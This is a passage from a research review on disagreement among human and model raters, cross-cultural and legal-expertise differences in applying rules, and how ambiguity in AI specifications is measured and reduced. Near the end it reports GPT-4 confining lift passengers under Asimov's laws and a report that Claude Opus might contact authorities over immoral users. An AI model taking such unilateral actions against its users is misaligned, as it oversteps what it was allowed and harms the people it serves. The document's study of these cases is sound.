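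Disagreement between models may be a better warning that people would disagree about a case than disagreement across repeated runs of one model. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same instructions for classifying political texts from 14 published studies. The models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the students. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a similar result. When models could answer "hard to say", they chose it more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed.

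Models still tend to underestimate how much people disagree about harm. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations. The models disagreed with one another noticeably less than the people did and avoided the highest rating. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of items. The paper cites earlier work in which people conflicted more often.

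### Noise or information?

Many developers treat disagreement between raters as noise. They assume that each item has a correct label, that raters sometimes choose the wrong one, and that averaging cancels out these mistakes. Averaging works well if the mistakes are independent and don't mostly go in the same direction. *Paved with True Intents* offers practical support for this approach, since its filter improved when pooled human labels replaced older ones.

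Aroyo et al. and Li et al. think that disagreement between raters often carries information about their values and experiences, and that averaging the ratings loses this information. In the conversation about lynching, most Black raters would have called the answer unsafe, but most White raters would not. The average rating therefore depends on who the raters are, and adding more raters of the same kind would not fix this.

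Both views are probably right about some cases. Three kinds of disagreement look the same in a single round of ratings, but should respond differently to further tests:

| Cause of disagreement | If the same person rates the item again | If the definition becomes clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Her answer may change even on clear cases | Little changes |
| An unclear boundary | Her answer changes mostly on borderline cases | Agreement rises |
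| Different values | Her answer stays the same | She may follow the definition but think it wrong |

There is some evidence for each. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three models applied detailed written definitions of harm, and the models were unanimous more often than the people. The researchers examined 91 cases where the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models, and found that people had often made the mistake of putting a conversation in one category when it belonged in two. People had also flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, which the researchers count as another failure to apply the definition. But these raters may believe that such threats are harmful, and so disagree with the definition.

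Unclear boundaries also contribute to disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models.

The best evidence for stable personal differences comes from Li and colleagues, who gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of another 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. If people differed only through random mistakes, a person's own ratings should not have helped. But they might have helped just because some people give high numbers to everything, which is weak evidence of what they consider harmful. A stricter test would subtract each person's average from their ratings, then check whether their earlier answers still predict which requests they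 find worse than other people do.

Asking the same raters again is the most direct test, and it is inexpensive. Each DICES rater judged each conversation only once. A company that repeated a tenth of its items a month later could estimate how much of its raters' disagreement would remain after everyone had a second chance to answer.

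## Differences between countries, and whose judgments models match

Many of the experiments so far were each run in a single country. Most of the volunteers who judged muddy feet and new shoes were Brazilian, the students who judged the king's speed limit were studying in Ireland, and the people who rated Ellen's consent were American. If people in different countries apply rules differently, some of the results may describe one country rather than people in general.

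### Text and purpose in 15 countries

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 countries in a survey experiment about which behaviours violate a rule. Participants tended to follow the rule's text over its purpose, but this tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others.

The differences came from how much people's moral opinion of an act affected their verdict on whether it broke the rule. Suppose a blind customer brings a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs, and people in two countries all agree that a guide dog is a dog and that bringing it in was not morally wrong. People in the first country set their moral opinion aside and say he broke the rule, while many in the second let that opinion affect their verdict and say he didn't. A better definition of "dog" would not resolve the disagreement, because they already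 agree about both the word and the morals.

The researchers also tested why people might prefer a rule's text. Pairs of players judged cases without communicating and had an incentive to give the same verdict as their partner. The incentive made them follow the literal meaning of the rules more closely. The explanation is that people with different morals can use the wording to coordinate their verdicts.

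The disagreement score d explains why this would work, since two people picked at random agree with probability 1 − d/2. Suppose 95% of people think a guide dog is a dog, but only 60% think the restaurant should let it in. Two players who answer by the word's literal meaning will match about 90% of the time, and two who answer by their moral views will match 52% of the time. A player who wants to match should therefore use the literal meaning, whatever she thinks of the result.

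Judges in different courts are in a similar position, since they are supposed to decide like cases alike without consulting one another, and the same paper found legal experts more textualist than laypeople. But a rule's wording helps people coordinate only if they agree about what it means more than they agree about morals. It would help little in deciding whether a toy car breaks a rule against vehicles in the park. The game also shows only that an incentive to agree can make people more literal, not that courts became textualist for this reason.

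### Laws that exist but could not exist

People in different countries also seem to share some ideas about what a law is. Fuller, who came up with the memorial truck example, also told the story of King Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, such as keeping his rules secret in a diary. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2021), in *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, turned the story's eight lessons into questions for 3,054 people in 11 countries. They asked one group whether there *are* laws that, for example, punish people for acts that were legal at the time, and the other group whether there *could be* such laws.

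On average, people asked about actual laws said about 54% of the time that those laws observe a given principle. People asked about possible laws said about 81% of the time that no law could violate it. These answers are inconsistent, because any law that exists is possible. The difference appeared in every country and for every principle, so people seem to have an idea of law that doesn't depend much on what they think their own legal system does.

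The difference varied a lot between countries. Asking about possible laws multiplied the odds of endorsing a principle by less than 1.6 in India and the United Kingdom, and by more than 7.5 in Brazil and Poland. Some of this variation may be due to recruitment rather than culture, because the researchers used online panels in India and the United Kingdom and recruited by word of mouth in Brazil and Poland. The question about possible laws also made people think more about what laws *should* be like, so some of those who endorsed a principle may have been judging what makes a good law rather than what counts as law.

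### Intentions and accidents

Countries differ more clearly in how much a good excuse reduces blame. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight of these were small traditional communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. In each story, a man stole a bag, poisoned a well, hit someone or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others he did it by accident or had a reason not to.

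Across all ten societies, acting on purpose or with a motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. It was not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa, a Fijian island where people in some contexts avoid speculating about others' reasons. Insanity and honest mistakes largely excused a blow in Los Angeles but not at all on Yasawa. Self-defence and necessity were good excuses almost everywhere, and no society excused a man because he believed that hitting people was right.

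*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) argues against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. Americans also ignore intentions in some contexts, such as speeding. In Madagascar, people believe that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. People who depend on scarce water may think that nobody should put anything into a well without being certain it is safe. They could agree with Californians that a reasonable mistake is an excuse, and disagree only about whether it was reasonable to mistake a harmful substance for a safe one.

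This is persuasive, but one of their statistics is weaker than it looks. They point out that in the ten-society data, the interaction between society and type of wrong was about twice as large as the interaction between society and intention. The first measures how severely each society judges each wrong, whatever the wrongdoer intended, so it reveals little about the role of intention. The effect of intention varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between types of wrong (0.25), which is a more relevant comparison. In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) treat culture as one of several influences, alongside time pressure and how closely the judge is related to the wrongdoer.

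Judgments of offensive language vary by region too. For the 2024 dataset D3CODE, Davani, Díaz and colleagues had more than 4,000 people from 21 countries in eight regions rate about 4,500 sentences for offensiveness. They also measured each person's moral values, such as concern for purity or loyalty. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and these values helped to explain the differences.

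### Which country do models resemble?

Three claims about language models and culture are easy to confuse: that models match people in some countries better than others, that a model's verdict changes with the language of the prompt, and that naming a country in the prompt brings the model closer to that country's people. Each could be true without the others. Most of the evidence concerns etiquette, values and moral dilemmas rather than whether someone broke a rule, so it bears only indirectly on the differences in textualism.

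To compare a model with a country, researchers often give it a values survey that people in many countries have answered. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common method, which turns each set of answers into a point (x, y) on a map and measures the straight line between the points:

distance = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

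The map summarises many answers in two coordinates, so a model can be close to a country on the map and still answer particular questions differently from people there.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports total distances between models' survey answers and those of six countries. When the prompt named no country, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 was closest to the United States, at a distance of 52. The distance was about 153 for France, about 154 for Iran, 168 for India and 252 for Japan. China was furthest away, at 258, so a model's answers need not resemble those of the country where it was built.

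Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) made the largest comparison, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in ten situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings, and then to rate the same scenarios with no society named.

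When no society was specified, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with people's actual answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90.

The models' estimates were also more accurate for more developed societies. Wealth may have little to do with this. These societies tend to have more typical norms, and most of the pattern disappeared when the researchers controlled for that and for the spread of each society's ratings. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), which tested older models, also warns that a model may match opinion in Western nations but deviate markedly from it elsewhere.

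*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) gives some evidence that models don't default to American judgments. It measured how often a model changed its answer to a question about a subjective concept when the user added "I am from" and a country. If a model already assumes its users are American, adding "I am from the US" should change few answers. But the United States was never the country that changed the answers least, and for two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, it changed them most. This measure doesn't compare the answers with those of real people, and a model may react to the statement itself, since a user who mentions their nationality presumably thinks it matters. Still, the result shows that whether a model seems American depends partly on the test.

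### The same question in another language

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 openly available models whether actions were permissible, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' verdicts differed substantially between languages. If the language had made them adopt its speakers' views, they should have matched Arabic speakers well in Arabic and Hindi speakers well in Hindi. The table shows how well they matched the majority verdicts of people who judged the dilemmas in each language, measured by F1 score (1 is a perfect match).

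| Language of the question and of the human judges | Match with the judges |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

On another set of cases, judged by Chinese annotators, the models matched those annotators best when the question was in Russian. Changing the language therefore changed the verdicts but did not reliably move them towards local opinion. A model could score low because it does not know local opinion or because it reads the local language badly. Asking models in English how Hindi speakers would judge the cases would help to separate these causes.

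People's verdicts also depend on language, and not always because of culture. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man to his death would save several others. Among people who spoke Spanish as a foreign language, 40% chose to sacrifice the man when they read the dilemma in Spanish, and 18% when they read it in English. Among people who spoke English as a foreign language, 47% did so in English and 19% in Spanish. Both groups were more willing to sacrifice the man when the language was foreign to them, whether it was Spanish or English. Similarly, if a model answers differently in Spanish, its answers don't necessarily reflect a Spanish point of view.

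Eriksson and colleagues came closer to testing that by varying the language and the society separately. Using the language of the original survey raised the average correlation between the models' estimates and the survey by only 0.04–0.12 for the 16 societies they tried. When they combined four societies with four languages, the models reported extra differences between societies, which were more accurate for two models but not for the other two. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes the two countries a useful check. No model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

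### What naming a country changes

*The American Ghost in the Machine* also told DeepSeek V3.1 to answer as "an average person from" a given country.

| Country | Distance from its people, no country named | Distance from its people, country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 98 |
| France | 153 | 209 |
| Iran | 154 | 126 |
| India | 168 | 81 |
| Japan | 252 | 98 |

Naming the country moved the model's answers closer to those of people in Japan, India and Iran, but further from those of people in France and the United States. The answers it gave as an average French person were closer to real Americans' answers (a distance of 60) than the answers it gave as an average American (98). These results are for one model, but they show that naming a country can make a model exaggerate differences between countries or get their direction wrong.

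The four newer models that Eriksson and colleagues tested mostly had the opposite problem of making societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across the 90 societies averaged 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a given scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, although it was higher for kissing and flirting. A developer who relied on such a model to adapt a rule to 90 societies would make adjustments that were too small and often for the wrong societies.

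*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) found larger benefits from naming a country. It used 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. According to the guide to national customs that the researchers used, Indonesians don't open presents immediately. The table shows how often three fairly small models gave advice that fit the guide.

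| What the prompt includes | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| The country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| The country and its norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| The country and a false norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

When no country was named, the models' advice fit the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than the norms of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. The norms came from a guide to customs, which describes each country in general terms, and the study did not ask Indonesians, for example, what they would do. A model could therefore score well by repeating a stereotype, which may be why these results look better than those from the comparison with survey answers.

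The last row of the table shows a more worrying result. When the prompt falsely claimed that Indonesians open presents at once, the models usually followed it and gave worse advice than when they were told nothing about the country. Blocking Llama from using the false sentence raised its share of fitting answers from 18% to 58%, almost exactly the share when the prompt stated no norm, so the models had not simply lacked the right answer.

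Training the models on examples with false norms raised their share of fitting answers in such cases to between 85% and 93%. This would protect a user from an error in a document the model has looked up, but it could also cause a problem, because norms vary within a country. If an Indonesian user says that people in her family open presents immediately, she is probably right about her family, and a model that has learned to rely on the guide might correct her.

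## Whether lawyers and philosophers classify differently

Most of the people in these experiments had no legal training. A critic could say that their answers matter little because judges usually decide what a legal word covers. Philosophers call this argument the expertise defence. When surveys suggested that irrelevant details sway the public's intuitions about thought experiments, some philosophers replied that philosophers' intuitions are more reliable, just as mathematicians' are in mathematics. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, describe a legal version, according to which professional judges apply legal concepts without the distortions found in the public.

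Training could change people's verdicts in at least three ways. It could move where a person draws a word's boundary, make her answers less noisy, or teach her a separate legal concept, so that she answers a different question when the context is legal. To compare these effects in the threshold model, suppose an untrained person has a cut-off of c = 0.5 and noise of σ = 0.2, and judges a case whose fit with the ordinary word is s = 0.6.

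| Effect of training | Yes to the ordinary question | Yes to the legal question | Two answers to the ordinary question differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% | 43% |
| Higher cut-off (c = 0.7) | 31% | 31% | 43% |
| Less noise (σ = 0.05) | 98% | 98% | 4% |
| Separate legal concept (legal fit s = 0.3) | 69% | 16% | 43% |

The expertise defence is most plausible if training reduces noise or teaches a concept that the law defines. If training only changes where lawyers draw the boundary of an ordinary word, they are not obviously more accurate than anyone else.

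### Ninety-six judges and a canoe

Tobia's third experiment tested whether members of the public had misused dictionaries and usage data only because they lacked legal skill. He surveyed 96 American judges, out of about 700 he had emailed, and 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia. Like the public, they judged the longer list of 25 items using their own understanding, the definition or the usage data.

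Judges agreed no more than law students or the public did on the hard cases. All three groups split roughly in half on whether a canoe is a vehicle. Nearly every judge who had the definition accepted canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as vehicles, while nearly every judge who had the usage data rejected them. All the judges who relied on their own understanding called a bus a vehicle, compared with 68% of those who had the usage data.

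Tobia calculated how often each tool led judges away from their own group's ordinary understanding, using the same cut-offs as for the public.

| Average error for "vehicle" | 50% cutoff | 75% cutoff | 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data, judges | 30.3% | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Usage data, public | 32.5% | 21.1% | 18.4% |
| Dictionary, judges | 29.9% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Dictionary, public | 33.8% | 41.9% | 49.9% |

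The one difference between judges and the public was that judges' odds of saying yes were about 1.5 times as high across all three methods, which would raise a 50% chance to about 61%. Judges seem to have used a slightly lower cut-off, but this may be due to age rather than legal training. The judges' average age was 59 and the public's was 37, and Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms found that older people set lower thresholds for category membership.

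Only about 32 judges used each method, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. The test also favours critics of the expertise defence, because law schools don't teach students what a vehicle is. Legal training should matter more when people apply a rule or interpret a word that the law defines.

### Setting moral opinion aside

Lawyers seem to apply rules differently from laypeople. In the 15-country survey experiment, Hannikainen and colleagues found that legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral evaluation of an act, and that this made them more textualist. According to a summary by Leiden University (2022), lawyers showed this tendency even when a literal reading of the rule conflicted with their moral view of the act.

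Lawyers and laypeople seem to differ more in how they interpret the question than in where they draw the boundary of a word. As in the comparison between countries, they can agree about both the word and the morals but still give different verdicts, because the lawyer may take the question to be about what the rule says, while the layperson may take it to be partly about whether the person did wrong.

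Whether lawyers are more accurate depends on what rules are. Hart's followers could say that legal training has removed a distraction, while Fuller's could say that it has taught lawyers to ignore something that matters. The comparison therefore can't establish the expertise defence by itself. It does show that surveying the public is a poor way to predict lawyers' verdicts when a rule's wording conflicts with morality.

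### Did the chairman do it on purpose?

Intention is a better test, because criminal law has its own account of it. American criminal codes often distinguish causing a result on purpose from merely causing it knowingly. In a well-known story by Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company says he doesn't care about the environment and approves a plan he knows will raise profits and harm it. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan helps the environment instead, most say he did not help it intentionally, although his attitude is the same.

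Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave both versions to 36 French judges, who averaged nearly 17 years' experience. The judges answered much as the public had. 86% said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, and 11% said he intentionally helped it. On a seven-point scale, their ratings averaged 5.67 for harm and 2.56 for help, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations.

These answers may not be mistakes, because some legal systems count certain foreseen harms as intended, and no prosecutor has to prove that someone intended a benefit. So the researchers gave another 32 judges a story in which both possible outcomes were bad. A mayor who cares only about traffic builds a road, and construction either temporarily disturbs the local animals or kills them. The average rating for whether he intentionally harmed the environment was 3.33 in the mild version and 5.18 in the severe one.

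That result is harder to defend, because if the amount of damage determines what someone intended, then whether you broke a vase on purpose depends partly on how much the vase was worth. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 3.1 points.

The mild version also has a flaw. Everything returns to normal after construction, so some judges may have thought there was no harm for the mayor to intend. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, tested this explanation in Germany using the same story. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations among 80 law students and almost 1.0 among 80 laypeople.

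Five law students said they had rejected the claim because the environment wasn't harmed at all. Without them, the difference among law students shrank to about 0.25 standard deviations and was no longer significant. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers asked for reasons only from people who had given low ratings. All five had also read the mild version, so removing them was bound to raise that version's average rating.

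Their second experiment was more convincing. They wrote four new stories in which the milder outcome was clearly harmful. In one, a doctor tests a new drug and his patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. Severity had no significant effect on ratings of intention among 194 law students or 200 laypeople. However, participants rated the two versions less than half a point apart in harmfulness, so a larger contrast might have had an effect. A follow-up, *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025), increased the contrast and still found no effect in either group.

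So the original result probably depended a lot on the story it used. With the new stories, lawyers and the public both ignored severity, so the results don't show that lawyers are better at ignoring it.

### An ordinary question and a legal one

Tobia separated the possible effects of training more directly in *Legal concepts and legal expertise* (2024). He compared 774 people in four groups, using a story in which a chairman's decision leads to foreseeable injuries. Some people judged in an ordinary context whether the chairman acted intentionally, and others judged this in a legal context. Higher ratings mean that people saw the act as more intentional.

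| Average rating | Ordinary context | Legal context |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| Students of other subjects | 4.54 | 4.97 |
| Law students | 4.48 | 3.96 |
| Judges | 3.69 | 3.05 |

In the ordinary context, law students gave almost the same average rating as other students. In the legal context, their average was one point lower. We would expect this if law school teaches a separate concept without changing the ordinary one.

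The judges fit that pattern only partly. They also gave lower ratings in the legal context, but about two thirds of the gap between them and the online workers already appeared in the ordinary context. Years of practice may have made judges stricter about the everyday word too, or people who become judges may have been stricter to begin with.

There is no sign that training made people agree more. The standard deviation of the judges' ratings was about 2.1 in each context, compared with about 1.8 for online workers. Training might still have made each judge's own ratings more consistent, but a researcher could measure that only by asking the same judges twice.

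More severe injuries raised the online workers' average rating from 4.61 to 5.45 but made no significant difference to the ratings of judges or law students. The ratings of students of other subjects didn't change significantly either, so the result isn't good evidence that legal training explains the difference.

Legal training also seems to do little to stop people from judging the person instead of the act. In *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer ran five experiments with 1,446 participants. People judged that morally bad directors had caused a harmful side effect more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than morally good ones, and legal professionals did the same as laypeople. Perhaps lawyers can set morality aside more easily when they have a written rule to apply. They have to infer intention, and may treat a person's character as evidence of it.

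### Law school or any university?

Punishment for failed crimes provides another test. Suppose a runner sprinkles hazelnuts on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad happened to contain peanuts, which he is allergic to. The law should treat the attempt the same in both versions, but earlier research found that people punish the runner *less* when the rival dies of the unrelated cause.

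Prochownik and Unterhuber (2018), in *Does the Blame Blocking Effect for Assignments of Punishment Generalize to Legal Experts?*, found this effect in Polish people without legal education and in first-year law students, but not in students who had studied law for more than a year. When they compared beginning and advanced law students again, using 318 new participants, the difference did not reappear, though it was still significant when they pooled the two experiments.

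A larger study suggests that legal training may explain little of this resistance. Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath (2021), in *Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited*, tested 1,008 German students, divided equally among beginning law, advanced law, philosophy and natural science. None of the four groups showed the blame-blocking effect. Among 252 people who had never studied at a university, it appeared in only one of two stories, where 19% gave no punishment if the victim died, compared with 7% if he survived. If the researchers had tested only advanced law students, they might have credited criminal law courses with a resistance that natural science students also showed.

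*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 other people. Gruesome descriptions of the harm swayed the judges and attorneys less, though they still showed some bias. The difference may come from their knowledge of the law or from having read about many injuries.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Studies of philosophers have generally counted against the expertise defence. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, as it does for other people. In 2015 they found that these effects persisted despite training and reflection. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later found slightly more favourable results, with expert ethicists doing better than laypeople on some tasks.

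Training might even create some order effects. A philosopher who has just given a verdict may try harder than most people to make the next one consistent with it, so the first case she sees would influence her later verdicts more.

The way a case is presented also affects how professional ethicists judge it. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, a large sample of them judged drivers in written or audiovisual traffic scenarios. They rated virtuous drivers more favourably in both formats. In the written scenarios, they sometimes rated drivers who broke a traffic rule more favourably than drivers who followed it, while in the audiovisual scenarios they tended to do the reverse. Without ratings from other people, the study can't show whether format affects ethicists more or less than it affects the public.

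### Telling a model to answer as a judge

A researcher who wants a lawyer's verdict from a language model can tell it to answer as a lawyer. Tobia's results suggest a way to test whether this role has the same effect as law school. If it does, the model's ratings of the chairman in an ordinary context should be the same whether it answers as a lawyer or as a student of another subject. In a legal context, its ratings as a lawyer should be lower. A model that only imitates a stereotype of strict lawyers would probably give lower ratings as a lawyer in both contexts.

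Role instructions had erratic effects on GPT-4o in Posner and Saran's experiment with a war crimes appeal. But the experiment concerned sympathy, so it provides little evidence about whether a role can change how a model applies a legal concept.

It is doubtful that an instruction can replace training, at least for people. The legal context had no effect on Tobia's online workers. Prochownik and colleagues told everyone in their hearing-loss experiment to imagine being a judge. That might be why severity didn't influence the laypeople, but the experiment had no group without the instruction for comparison.

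### Whose answers to collect

The right comparison group depends on what the survey is for. A court that wants to know whether ordinary readers had fair notice of a law should survey the public, even if lawyers are more consistent. A lawyer who wants to predict a jury should survey people eligible to serve on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* suggests that philosophers who claim to describe a concept "we" all share need both lay and legal samples.

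For a term that the law defines, such as intention, the best people to ask are practising judges or lawyers from the same legal system. German law can treat a harm as intended when someone foresaw it without wanting it, so a German judge and an American one might disagree about whether the chairman intended the harm, even if both apply the law correctly. Law students are easier to recruit, but in Tobia's experiment their ratings were 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than the judges' in both contexts.

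## What remaining disagreement means for writing rules for AI systems

A specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. In one common training method, a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and the developer trains the system on these judgments. The principles contain ordinary words such as "harm" and "respect", so whoever applies them has to decide the borderline cases. In training, another model often makes these decisions, unlike in court, where a judge publishes her reasons and a higher court can overrule her.

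In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift, under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. One passenger told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. Later, a couple who seemed unaware of this got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside, then let them out later because it reasoned that holding them longer might do more harm than good. Asimov's law leaves open whether confinement is a harm and how it compares with a risk of infection, so GPT-4 had to decide both.

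Real specifications may produce similar surprises. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues mention Anthropic's report that Claude Opus might try to contact the authorities if it concluded that a user's behaviour was "egregiously immoral". They think vague principles about reducing risks to humanity could encourage this, though they accept that a causal link is hard to show.

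### The same principles, applied by different models

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result of applying a principle depends on which model applies it. They had models write short principles to explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, such as "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity." Six models then applied the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they favoured the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

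Part of this disagreement is noise. When a single model applied the same principles twice, its answers conflicted 19.5% of the time. Answers from two different models conflicted about 27% of the time, so a company that used one model throughout would remove less than a third of the conflict.

A list of principles also leaves open what to do when the principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared two methods. In one, a model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle had one vote and the majority won. The two methods chose the same answer 73.4% of the time. Rewriting weak principles raised this to 78.4%, but agreement between different models rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%. The researchers conclude that a constitution can only be evaluated together with whatever applies it.

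Most of these principles were about style and usefulness. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested moral and practical conflicts using OpenAI's Model Spec, which is much more detailed and includes examples. They generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict and gave them to 12 models from four companies. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

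Three models then judged whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers as non-compliant or unclear, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 37% and OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. If they had flagged answers at random at these rates, they would have agreed on slightly more than half.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. o3 judged the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude judged it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. Both models had read the same passage about factual accuracy, which apparently leaves unclear whether an omission can violate it. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most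 of them to differences in interpretation like this one, rather than to oversights.

They also found a sign that some rules contradict each other. When the five OpenAI models gave very different answers to a request, a majority of the judges flagged all five as breaking the rules 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the answers were similar. In those cases, there may be no answer that complies. For example, some requests are dangerous but could come from a genuine researcher. Answering breaks a safety rule, but refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. The specification needs to establish which rule takes priority, so defining either one more precisely wouldn't help much.

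These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to force a conflict. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may agree more.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

He and colleagues measure a rule's ambiguity by giving it to a panel of model interpreters and calculating the entropy of their verdicts. If a share p of the panel says that an answer complies, the entropy is

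H = −[p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p)]

Entropy, like the disagreement score d, runs from 0 to 1. A panel of five that splits four to one has an entropy of 0.72 and a d of 0.64. The two scores always rank yes-or-no cases in the same order.

The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five models apply them to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened on more than 85%. Dissent on more than half of the conversations can occur even when each model usually agrees with the rest. If each of five judges independently departed from an obvious verdict 15% of the time, at least one would dissent on about 56% of conversations.

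The first of two remedies the researchers tried was to keep the rules and tell the models how to read them, using 12 instructions based on principles courts use to interpret statutes. One instruction required a narrow reading, close to textualism, and another required a broad reading that served the rule's purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models received no instruction. How much the instructions helped varied, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

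The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new versions and kept the one that produced the least disagreement. This time the panel was a single model that followed each of the 12 reading instructions in turn. The table shows the average entropy on 5,000 conversations not used for the rewriting.

| Original rule for an answer | Entropy | Rewritten rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
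| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Don't promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and property | 0.345 | Don't infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

The first rewrite seems to have made the rule more consistent by making it less demanding. A soup recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so readers of the original rule could disagree about whether the recipe complies. It doesn't promote torture either, so it complies with the new rule. This is an improvement if the company only wanted a ban on promoting torture, but if it also wanted the chatbot to object when a user praises torture, the rewrite removed that duty. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the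 researchers acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. An average over ordinary conversations also reveals little about difficult ones, such as a request to write a sympathetic speech for a torturer in a play.

### Scoring a policy on difficult cases

Dong and colleagues focus on difficult cases, which they find by showing GPT-5 two alternative policies and asking for situations that comply with one and violate the other. Their measure, DELTA, is the average of d over a set of cases, so its value depends on which cases and raters the researcher chooses. The raters can be real people or simulated personas.

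Suppose a company's policy is "The assistant must not give medical advice." Four people judge whether the policy permits the assistant's answer in each of four cases, scoring 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for undecided.

| What the assistant does | Verdicts | Within-person part | Between-person part | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
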